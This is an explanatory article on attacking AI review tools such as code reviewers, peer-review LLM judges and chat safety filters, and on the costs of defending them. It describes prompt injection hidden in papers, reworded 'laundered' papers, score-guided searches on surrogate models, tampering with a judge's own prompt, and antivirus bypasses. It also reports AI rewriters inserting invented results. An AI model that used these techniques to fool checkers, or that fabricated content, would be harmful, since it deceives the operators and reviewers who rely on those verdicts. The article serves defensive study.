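# Security attacks on AI review tools

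## What an AI review tool is and how it can be attacked

An AI review tool is software that uses an AI model to assess content and report whether it is sound or safe. The content may come from people or from other AI systems. Software companies use review tools to look for bugs in new code, conferences use them to comment on scientific papers, and chatbot operators use them to stop harmful requests. The tool includes everything it needs to run, such as accounts, keys, logs and storage. The part that produces the verdict is called the checker. It may be a small classifier or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that scores, ranks or approves content according to criteria it is given.

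People who submit content often have a stake in the verdict, and some cheat. They may tailor the content to exploit a known weakness in the tool, or break into the tool and take the data, keys and permissions it holds.

### Four review tools

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, sells a code reviewer called Copilot code review. GitHub says that when a developer opens a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository), the tool analyses the entire repository for context, comments on the change and suggests fixes.

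The AI conference AAAI used an AI tool to review papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. The tool wrote one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

A chat filter sits between a user and a chatbot and checks the messages going in, the answers coming out, or both. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models for this work, which take a policy and a piece of content as separate inputs and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. Traditional filters are classifiers that developers train on thousands of labelled examples, and they never receive the policy. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer design,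 Jev from the company TypeSafe AI, with both kinds. The developer fixes a list of questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without generating any text.

The last example is a browser add-on that checks a user's AI chats. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a Chrome extension for ChatGPT and Claude. One component monitors the open chat. Another runs in the background, stores credentials for an AI provider (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a computer system), and sends material to that provider for analysis. Such add-ons can read entire chats. The security company Koi found that Urban VPN, an extension with over six million users that advertised "AI protection" for prompts and answers, was sending whole conversations to its publisher's servers.

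### From submission to verdict

In the AAAI system, an author uploads a paper as a PDF. Software resamples the images, and a program called olmOCR converts the file to markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. The model receives both the PDF and the markdown, plus a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) on when to rely on each.

This conversion step matters for security because the text that reaches the model can differ from the page a person sees. In the AAAI pilot, the differences were accidental. Participants complained of misread equations and tables, and a few papers needed manual conversion. Copilot code review skips log files, SVG images and the files that list a project's dependencies, so a pull request can contain changes the tool never checks.

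Next, the tool combines the paper's content with the review criteria in a prompt. The AAAI system did this five times per paper, for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage's prompt also included the prompts and results of all earlier stages, so an early error could in principle affect every later stage. In two stages the model could run Python code, and in one it could search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second automatic check followed, and a person inspected the problems it flagged.

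The tools differ most in how their verdicts are used. At AAAI, the verdict was prose for humans to weigh. In a chat filter, software parses the output and acts on it immediately. Jev's vendor recommends blocking a message when the probability of a listed hazard reaches 0.70 and sending it to review from 0.35. A severity score of 2 or more changes "review" to "block". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns about applications that put a model's output directly into a web page or a command without human supervision. In these applications, an attacker who can influence the model's output also influences what the software does next.

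Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging step as a function. In simplified notation:

R = P(X, C)

X is the content under review. It can be a single item to give an absolute score, a pair to compare, or a longer list to rank. C is the evaluation context, which consists of instructions, criteria, worked examples, the prompt template, and sometimes the interaction history. P is the language model, and R is the verdict. For a traditional classifier, C is not written down at run time, because the criteria exist only as patterns the model learned from labelled examples.

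The operator chooses P, writes C and relies on R. The security problem is that R also depends on X, which an outsider writes, and the outsider may want a particular R.

The outsider can sometimes write part of C too. GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot code review now takes its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, rather than the branch that would receive them. This lets a team try out instructions before merging them, but it also lets whoever opens a pull request supply some of the instructions for its review. That control is valuable to an attacker. Al Masoud and colleagues report an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot, across five models and four tasks, in which attacks on the judge's own prompt had a success rate 15 percentage points higher, on average, than attacks through the submitted text.

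### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although its operator meant it to be data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow the line instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

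NIST divides prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's primary user and types in the injected text. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party who plants the text in a document, web page or other resource that the system will later take in.

Attacks on paper review are indirect, since the conference runs the tool and the author only supplies a file. The same is true of grant review, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the applicant's submission as the kind of document that indirect injection exploits. A person attacking a chat filter usually types into it directly. Code review is harder to classify, because the person who opens a pull request may also request the review, which looks direct, but the repository's owners bear the harm. A browser add-on is meant to protect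 its own user, so hostile text would have to come from elsewhere, such as a web page that the chatbot quotes.

A related term is jailbreak, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses for cases where the user works against the intent of the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful material. Catching jailbreaks is one of the main jobs of a chat filter. Since the filter is often a language model too, Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) asks why a trick that works on the chatbot should not also work on the filter.

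The attack is possible because a language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), containing both the operator's criteria and the outsider's content, and predicts the next token. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that no such fix can be applied to language models because they do not distinguish between data and instructions internally; there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

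Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data. Li and colleagues, for example, put the criteria for their LLM judges in a system prompt and enclosed the content in tags labelling it as a message. Developers can also train a model to give the operator's instructions priority over anything in the data. Both measures help, but the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and nothing enforces the model's learned tendency to follow them. Red Hat puts the best benchmark result for priority training at around 95%, with some results as low as 72%.

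So the boundary exists, but it is soft. When Li and colleagues tested crude commands on current systems, telling the judge to ignore its question overturned none of the blocks in their chat-moderation task. The weakness also affects models that don't write text. Jev, for example, returns only probabilities, but its documentation acknowledges that adversarial content can change its answers.

### A false verdict, or control of the tool

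Attackers want one of two things from a review tool. The first is a false verdict: a harmful message passes the filter, or a dangerous code change gets a clean review. NIST classes this as an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces what the attacker wants in place of what it is for. (Some attackers may only want to cause disruption. Li and colleagues describe one who pushes ordinary messages into the human review queue until the reviewers have little attention left for the bad ones.)

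The second goal is control of the tool or its data. A review tool may hold private code, unpublished papers, chat logs and the credentials that give access to them. An attacker can try to get these with conventional methods, such as using a stolen key, that don't depend on the checker's judgment. If the checker can use tools of its own, the attacker can also try prompt injection. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker the tools directly.

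The danger depends heavily on what the checker can do. A classifier that can only return a number may return the wrong one, but it can't run a program or send a file. A checker with a code interpreter and web search, like the one at AAAI, needs protection against attacks that misuse those tools as well as against wrong results.

A false verdict can let an attacker run malicious code. By default, Copilot's reviews do not count toward the approvals that a repository requires before a merge, but an optional GitHub feature, still in public preview, makes an approving review from Copilot count as a colleague's would. If a repository has switched this on and requires one approval, a false approval from Copilot is enough to meet the requirement for merging malicious code. Once merged, that code runs with whatever access the project has.

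An attacker who can read the tool's files learns C exactly and can prepare submissions to suit it. An attacker who can edit C may not need to change the submissions. Al Masoud and colleagues describe how Ding and colleagues subtly reworded a judge's rubric. The judge's accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by as much as 27.9%, but its results on the validation benchmarks stayed steady, so an operator who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the drop. An attacker with a credential that can post approvals doesn't need to fool the checker.

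### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to obtain a false verdict depends partly on the attacker's access to the checker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Full access to the model** (white-box). The attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output.
- **Queries that return scores.** The attacker can submit anything and gets back probabilities or similar numbers, but has no view of the inside.
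- **Queries that return only the verdict.** The attacker submits content and learns the final label or text.

Scores are much more useful to an attacker than verdicts alone. Suppose a filter blocks at 0.70, and an attacker's first draft scores 0.95 and the second scores 0.80. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that the second draft is an improvement and keep going in that direction, while one who sees only verdicts gets "block" both times.

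All three levels occur among real tools. Anyone can download the gpt-oss-safeguard models, so a platform that runs one unmodified has a checker whose parameters are public, even if its policy is private. Jev returns probabilities, and an attacker can buy access at $0.042 per million input tokens and test drafts without querying the target. Copilot's overview comment gives a verdict without a score, stating whether the change is ready to approve. By default, people whose licence comes from outside the organisation that owns the repository can request these reviews, though owners can restrict this. An AAAI author received only one review, after submitting, so could not test drafts beforehand. Such an author would have to practise on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the checker.

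An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the design, such as the wording of the criteria or the thresholds. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to defences for language models and also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because testing against a weak attacker makes any defence look strong.

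The assumption that an attacker knows the tool's prompt is often true for review tools. Jev's vendor publishes its recommended questions in a guide for developers, so Li and colleagues treat an attacker who knows them as the realistic default. Copilot's custom instructions can be stored in the repository under review. Biswas and colleagues published details of their prompts after the conference. Hidden prompts can also leak. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of them for some combinations of model and dataset.

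Most people who submit a paper or a pull request will not compute gradients, and keeping the criteria private does slow an attacker somewhat. NIST calls attacks with minimal knowledge the most practical kind, and says that researchers study full-knowledge attacks mainly to test the worst case. But leaked criteria are harder to replace than a leaked cipher key, which can be regenerated in a moment. The operator must rewrite the criteria or change the model, and the replacement may well have the same weakness.

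## How attackers find and use a checker's blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of bad content that a checker regularly lets through, or a harmless feature that regularly improves its verdict. An outsider who finds one can use it repeatedly. Security researchers were doing this to commercial products before LLM judges came into use, and two cases from 2019 show the methods. In one, researchers built a copy of an e-mail filter using scores that the filter exposed. In the other, they reverse-engineered an antivirus program on their own computer.

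### The copied e-mail filter

The spam filter sold to companies by Proofpoint, an e-mail security firm, scored each message and wrote the scores into its headers, technical lines that mail programs normally hide. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code and collected scores for training a model that imitates the filter. An attacker could study this surrogate model, nicknamed Proof Pudding, to learn which features of an e-mail improve its score, and then write malicious e-mails with those features. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws lists this danger as *CVE-2019-20634*.

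The sender of an e-mail does not normally see the headers that the recipient's filter adds. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the scores in those headers leaked through undeliverable mail. Some customers' systems accepted messages for addresses that did not exist. The filter scored such a message, and the mail server behind the filter, unable to deliver it, returned it to the sender with the score still attached. An attacker could therefore collect a score for each message sent to an invented address.

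Proofpoint rated the flaw low severity, 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company changed its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that updated in real time for each recipient. These points are reasonable, but frequent updates mainly limit how long a copy stays accurate. An interim score is also still useful to an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one. The practical damage is hard to judge because neither the catalogue entry nor Proofpoint's reply gives the share of malicious e-mails that a copy would have helped get past the filter.

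Proofpoint now discloses less about its models. In a June 2026 description of its detection systems, the company withholds its training methods to protect them (Proofpoint, 2026). It also says it routinely retrains its models using misses and false alarms that analysts have confirmed.

### The Cylance antivirus bypass

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found one trick that would work on almost any file.

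The researchers turned on detailed logging and saw that the product scored each file from -1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). They learned roughly how the product worked from patents and public talks. They then wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function, so they could test any file privately as often as they liked.

The model measured about 7,000 features of a file. Most looked hard to change without breaking the program, but many depended only on which pieces of text the file contained, and anyone can add text. The product also had a short list of approved program families that could override the main score, and one of them was a popular online game. Skylight guessed that the developers had retrained the model to accept the game and had left it biased towards the game's text. Skylight copied text from the game onto the end of a well-known hacking tool, and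 the tool's score rose from -852 to +999.

The researchers repeated this on 384 malicious files. When they added the text several times, the product rated 88.54% of the files benign. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate. SC Media reported that the company also disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal". Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker could expect to succeed within a few files.

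SC Media suggested that the developers may have approved the game to stop false alarms about it, in which case a fix meant for honest users created the blind spot.

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing the bypass without warning Cylance first. Cylance released a patch three days after publication. The patch added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the flaw was completely fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room for similar tricks. In September 2019 Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had said that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not verify this.

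A similar mistake came to light in 2026 in Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, where the affected part used written rules instead of a trained model. The security firm InfoGuard decrypted the product's behaviour rules and found broad exceptions in them. According to *Decrypting and Abusing Paloalto Cortex XDR*, a copy of the firm's account posted by fr0stb1rd, one short piece of text in a program's launch command switched off about half of the behavioural detections. Palo Alto removed the global exceptions at the end of February. It could delete the faulty lines, whereas Cylance had to change a model in which the bias was spread over many numbers, which may be why CERT doubted that Cylance's patch covered every variant.

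### How outsiders learn a checker's habits

The easiest place for an attacker to start is the instructions that conferences publish for reviewers. Anyone can paste these into a language model to get a rough stand-in for an AI reviewer. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, built test judges this way from five conferences' instructions. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, adapted a prompt from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that used AI reviewers.

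An attacker can also get access to the real checker through a trial account, a paid service or an installed copy. Malware writers routinely do this. Until May 2025 they could use AVCheck, a website that ran a file through real antivirus programs and showed which ones detected it. Criminals then changed the file until no program detected it, according to Techzine's *Dutch police takes Counter Antivirus service AVCheck offline*. American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized the site and three related domains after making undercover purchases. They alleged links between the services and known ransomware groups, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*.

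Attackers can test LLM judges sold as a service in the same way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, prepared hostile answers on their own systems and then submitted them to Alibaba's PAI-Judge through its public interface. The standard attacks failed, but a combination of two techniques changed the verdict. The researchers reported this to Alibaba, but an attacker with the same access could have kept it secret.

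An explanation can help an attacker even more than a score, because it shows what to change. Honest authors also use reviews to revise their papers, but if an AI review lists a missing failure analysis as a weakness, an attacker can add a paragraph that looks like one without doing the analysis.

Attackers can also automate the search for blind spots. Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security firm Outflank, trained a small language model by trial and error against Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a business security product. The computing cost about $1,350, according to the slides for *Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025). The finished model produced malware that got past Defender about 8% of the time, according to *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

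An attacker who can't reach the real checker can practise on a surrogate, because different models share weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same 60 papers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with only 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers of those papers. The researchers advise caution with a sample this small. Models trained on similar data tend to give high and low scores to similar content, so content that scores well with one has a fair chance of scoring well with another.

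To test whether attacks carry over between models, Kaneko tailored the abstracts of papers to one AI reviewer and then showed them to others. The original papers scored 2.7 on average. The tailored versions averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the model they were written for and 3.2 to 3.8 with other models. These averages combine the rating scales of five conferences, so only the comparison is meaningful. On these numbers, an attacker who practised on the wrong model still got about a third to two thirds of the gain.

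### Checkers that reward style

Many blind spots exist because the checker responds to how content is written. During training, a model learns which features tend to go with good work, such as confident, orderly prose, and an attacker can present poor work in that style.

An LLM judge's verdict may have little to do with the content of an answer. Li, Xu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question still won a high share of comparisons on two popular benchmarks. In another experiment, adding a short phrase unrelated to the task to an answer raised scores. Al Masoud and colleagues note in their survey that LLM judges can also favour an answer because of its place in the list. These results are old and come from particular judges.

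Two studies from 2026 looked at subtler changes, of a kind that authors could make to real papers.

Baumann and colleagues had an AI reviewer review 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 10. They then gave each paper and its review to a language model, told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score, and had the AI reviewer rate the new version. They called this "paper laundering". They tried all 24 combinations of four instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. One of the instructions also told the rewriter to phrase the paper in a way that would bias an automated reviewer.

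The score rose by 0.45 points on average across all combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. Each paper needed one rewrite, which cost about $0.25. The newer rewriting model, GPT-5.4, produced larger gains than GPT-5.1. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier findings that language models favour text from their own model family.

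A rise of 0.45 is modest. The prompt's rating scale runs in steps of two, with 4 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it, so the average gain is less than a quarter of a step. It would help a borderline paper but do little for a weak one. Still, the method takes almost no effort, and if many authors used it, those who wrote their own papers would be at a disadvantage.

Despite the term "laundering", it is not clear how much of the gain came from style. Per paper, the rewriters added about 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29, and added about 34 words of emphasis such as "robust" and removed 23. However, they had also been given the reviewer's complaints and told to address every one. When the researchers read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, most changes were stylistic, but one paper had a whole new section of invented accuracy figures, and another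 had a new theorem without a proof in the original. The 0.45 gain is therefore the combined effect of smoother prose, direct replies to the review and, in some papers, fabrication. This may be worse for the reviewer's security than a pure style effect, because the invented results apparently did not stop these papers from scoring higher.

Kaneko's experiment isolates the effect of wording much better. The attack changed only the wording of the abstract. In each round, a language model wrote eight versions of the abstract, the AI reviewer scored the full paper eight times with each version, and the average scores went back to the language model as examples to learn from. After 32 rounds, the program kept the highest-scoring version. The program discarded any version whose meaning was too far from the original's by an automatic measure, or whose wording was much less predictable than the original's.

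The test used 128 manuscripts per conference that the conference had not accepted and the AI reviewer had rated below half of the maximum score. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 served as reviewers, and five models took turns as the attacker. For comparison, Kaneko produced the same number of rewordings without feeding any scores back.

| Conference (scale) | Original | Reworded without feedback | Reworded with feedback |
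|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML 2025 (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR 2025 (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI 2025 (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

The ranges in the last column cover the different attacking models. At the fifth conference, ACL, scores rose from 2.1 to between 2.8 and 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Because the papers were chosen for their low scores, some were probably unlucky and would do better on any second reading. The column without feedback roughly shows the size of this effect, which is much smaller than the gains from the guided search. Three doctoral students also compared 64 of the abstracts with their originals, using a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means exactly the same meaning. Their average ratings for the attacked abstracts were between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary rewording, so a human reader would have had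 little reason to rate the paper differently.

Kaneko's attack produced larger gains than that of Baumann and colleagues, even though it changed far less text. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the papers and reviewing models differ. Access to scores is still a likely reason for the larger gains, since Kaneko needed 2,048 scored readings for each paper, while Baumann and colleagues used a single review.

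Laundering also breaks no current conference rules, according to Baumann and colleagues, because authors may use AI to improve their writing. Conferences do forbid planting hidden commands to the reviewer.

### Missing knowledge, and different versions of the content

A checker will also miss faults that it lacks the information or skill to find. For example, a reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell the invented accuracy figures from real ones if they are plausible. A human expert has the same problem, but may know that such a result is unlikely, or ask for the code. Baumann and colleagues cite research in which AI reviewers misclassified flaws in methods, and their own AI reviewers often asked stock questions that would fit any paper. In 21.7% of its reviews, Claude asked a question of the form "How does the method handle X?"

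Baumann and colleagues tested how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR papers that had both kinds of review. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, human scores reached 0.82 and AI scores 0.71. The gap is only a rough measure of the skill AI reviewers lack. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their scores helped determine the decisions, and acceptance is itself a noisy guide to quality.

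An attacker can exploit missing context by putting a fault where the checker has nothing to compare it with. In code review, for example, a change may look harmless on its own and be dangerous only when combined with a setting stored elsewhere.

The remaining source of blind spots is a difference between what the checker reads and what people or programs use. In the Cylance bypass, the attacker added text to the end of a malicious program file. Windows ran the program as before, but the checker counted the text as evidence about the program, so the attacker could change the verdict without changing the malware's behaviour.

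Attackers can exploit similar blind spots in AI paper reviewers. Baumann and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who raised AI review scores by swapping characters and substituting synonyms in particular parts of a paper. A swapped character that a person would read past changes the tokens a language model receives. File conversion can add to the difference between what a person and a model read, as it did unintentionally in the AAAI pilot when equations were misread. Authors have also created such differences deliberately by hiding commands to AI reviewers in white text on a white page.

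These causes need different fixes. Better training may reduce a checker's preference for style, but it can't supply a file the checker never received. An operator can close some gaps between versions with ordinary engineering, such as making the checker ignore parts of a file that the computer will never run.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low miss rate gives less protection than it seems to when an attacker can try many times. Let p be the miss rate, and suppose the attacker makes n independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

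1 − (1 − p)^n

If a checker misses 1% of bad content, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of getting at least one past it. The next table shows how many attempts an attacker needs at other miss rates.

| Miss rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 8% | 9 | 36 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

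The 8% row matches the rate reported for Avery's model against Microsoft Defender. When the miss rate is low, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate, so cutting the miss rate to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That may deter a person who writes each attempt by hand, but it is a small obstacle for a program. At the $0.25 that Baumann and colleagues paid to rewrite a paper, 300 versions would cost $75.

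The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcomes don't affect one another. In practice this is rarely exactly true, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low.

If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same content, submitting it 300 times is no better than submitting it once. Slightly edited versions help little if they all keep the feature that the checker detects. An average miss rate doesn't show this. If 1% of malicious files always pass and the other 99% never do, the miss rate is 1%, but an attacker with a single file has a 1% chance of success however often they submit it. An attacker with 300 different files has a 95% chance that at least one passes. LLM judges often vary from one run to the next, which is why Kaneko averaged eight scores for each version. When the judge varies, even an unchanged submission may pass on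 a later try.

The formula understates the risk when attackers get feedback, because an attacker who learns from each result raises p. In Kaneko's comparison, the same number of rewordings raised NeurIPS scores by 0.2 points without feedback and by 0.6 to 2.5 points with it. An attack that works on one piece of content can also work on others. Once Skylight had worked out the Cylance model, the same added text worked on most malicious files.

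The defender can move p the other way by blocking the attacker or updating the checker during the attack. Some attackers also get very few attempts. An author who submits to a conference once has n = 1 and can't try again after a rejection until the next deadline, but can make thousands of attempts on a surrogate beforehand.

### What operators can do, and what it costs

Operators can hide scores, limit queries or watch for people who probe the checker. Each of these also affects honest users.

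If the AI reviewer had hidden its scores, Kaneko's program would have had little to learn from. Proofpoint told customers that they could remove the score header without weakening the filter, but customers mostly used that header to see the results in other systems, so removing it would have made their work harder. The company's main recommendation was to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached the server, so that no bounced messages would carry scores back to strangers. This keeps the scores available to the people who run the system and hides them from everyone else, which seems the better choice wherever the two groups are separate.

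In paper review, the author is both a possible attacker and the person the review is meant to help. A verdict without reasons would give a cheat less information about the checker's blind spots, but it would be nearly useless to someone trying to improve a paper.

Hiding the criteria or the model has a similar drawback. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the system prompts and model versions of their AI tools so that outsiders can test them for bias, but the same details would help an attacker build a good surrogate. Secrecy does offer some protection. Kaneko's tailored abstracts gained less with reviewers they had not been written for, though they still gained. But secrecy can also hide a tool's bad design from the people who depend on the tool. VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports InfoGuard's argument that encrypting the rules could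 create a false sense of safety. Attackers who broke the encryption could see broad exceptions in the rules that customers could not.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. If a reviewer allows ten readings per paper, a search that needs 2,048 is impossible on that reviewer. If the reviewer misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give an attacker less than a 10% chance of success. But an attacker who opens 50 accounts gets 500 attempts, which raises the chance to over 99%, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open an account.

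Query limits do not prevent laundering, which needs only one review, or practice on a surrogate model. They would not have stopped Skylight either, because Cylance shipped the model inside the product and the researchers ran it themselves. The limits also obstruct honest users, such as a developer who pushes a dozen small corrections to one pull request in an afternoon and wants each one checked. Strict identity checks on new accounts would shut out some legitimate newcomers.

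Monitoring for probing can work when the operator can see the attacker's tests. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes an extortion case in which the attacker installed an old version of Cortex XDR on a virtual machine to test a tool for disabling it. The attacker did not realise that this copy was connected to its vendor, Palo Alto Networks. Investigators from Unit 42, the company's incident response team, got into the test machines, found a set of the attacker's tools and identified one of the people involved.

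Careful attackers run their tests where security companies can't see them. VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, stores everything that users upload, so security companies can learn from a criminal's tests. AVCheck kept its paying customers' tests private, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*. Dutch and American authorities seized AVCheck, but attackers could still test privately by running their own copy of a security product offline.

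For honest users, the main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. To recognise a series of similar attempts, the operator must keep and compare earlier submissions, which may be unpublished papers or private code. Monitoring can also flag honest users as attackers. Someone who gets a bad verdict, changes a few lines and resubmits is behaving like an attacker, but is usually just fixing the problem. An operator who blocks this pattern automatically will punish people for following the tool's advice.

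A less intrusive approach is to look for signs of manipulation in the review itself. When Kaneko's attack raised a score, the review's text did not become noticeably more positive. A program could therefore flag reviews whose scores are much more positive than their comments and pass them to a person. Kaneko also tried rewording the abstract again before the AI reviewer saw it, which undid part of the gain. A defender who didn't know where the attack was would have to reword paragraphs at random, and rewording up to ten other paragraphs this way helped less. Rewording also means the tool reviews sentences the author did not write, and a small change of wording in a technical paper can introduce an error.

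## Instructions hidden in the material under review

An author who wants a better verdict can also use prompt injection, by adding an instruction to the submission to praise the work or disregard the review criteria. This takes a minute and requires no earlier review or surrogate model.

Authors usually hide the instruction from human readers. A PDF stores text as character codes, along with information on how to draw each character. People see the drawn characters, but software that prepares a paper for a language model often extracts the codes. The model can therefore read text that a person can't see, such as white text on a white page or text in one-point type. In experiments for *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a less obvious method, altering a font so that the codes for an instruction appeared on the page as ordinary text, such as a copyright notice.

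Hidden text doesn't always reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, added hidden instructions to the conclusions of rejected papers. One of the review systems it tested usually cut off the conclusion because its model could take in only a limited amount of text. The test could be completed only by pasting the instruction directly into that model's input.

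If the injected text reaches the model, the model processes it together with the real criteria. Some injected text is a plain command, and some gives the model a false reason for a high score. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) sorts 15 techniques into three families: disguised commands, pretexts (such as a claim that a software test needs an example with top marks), and invented support such as expert endorsements.

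### The submission and the judge's own prompt

Anyone who can submit a paper can hide text in it, but this gives them control over only the content under review. An attacker can change the criteria themselves by tampering with the judge's own prompt. This normally requires access to the operator's systems, unless the tool takes some of its instructions from the submitter, as Copilot code review does.

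Hidden text in a paper affects the verdict on that paper, while an altered prompt can affect every verdict the tool gives. Anyone can find hidden text in the file later, but an altered prompt leaves no trace in the submissions, so the operator has to look for it in the tool's settings and change records.

In peer review, the model judging a paper is often a chatbot that a reviewer uses privately, sometimes against the rules. The conference then can't control the prompt and may not know that a model was involved. The author doesn't know either, and adds the hidden instruction in case a reviewer uses a chatbot.

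### Hidden prompts in research papers

Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls hiding instructions in papers an obvious extension of hiding them in résumés to fool sorting software. He thinks the first example dates from early 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl convinced Microsoft's Bing that he was an expert on time travel.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* made the use of hidden prompts in papers widely known. Its reporters found them in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review), most of them in computer science. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The prompts were one to three sentences long, and some listed merits for the review to praise.

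Ten days later the journal *Nature* reported 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nikkei had counted a similar number of papers but far fewer institutions, probably because it included only those of lead authors. At least one of the papers had been online since December 2024.

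A KAIST professor who had co-authored one of the papers called the prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar case. It compares the hidden prompt to hot sauce that someone puts in their own lunch to catch a thieving colleague, since both affect only people who break the rules.

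ICML rejected this defence in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. It classed a hidden prompt meant to win a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though it forbade reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML argued that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is likewise guilty of misconduct, although the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

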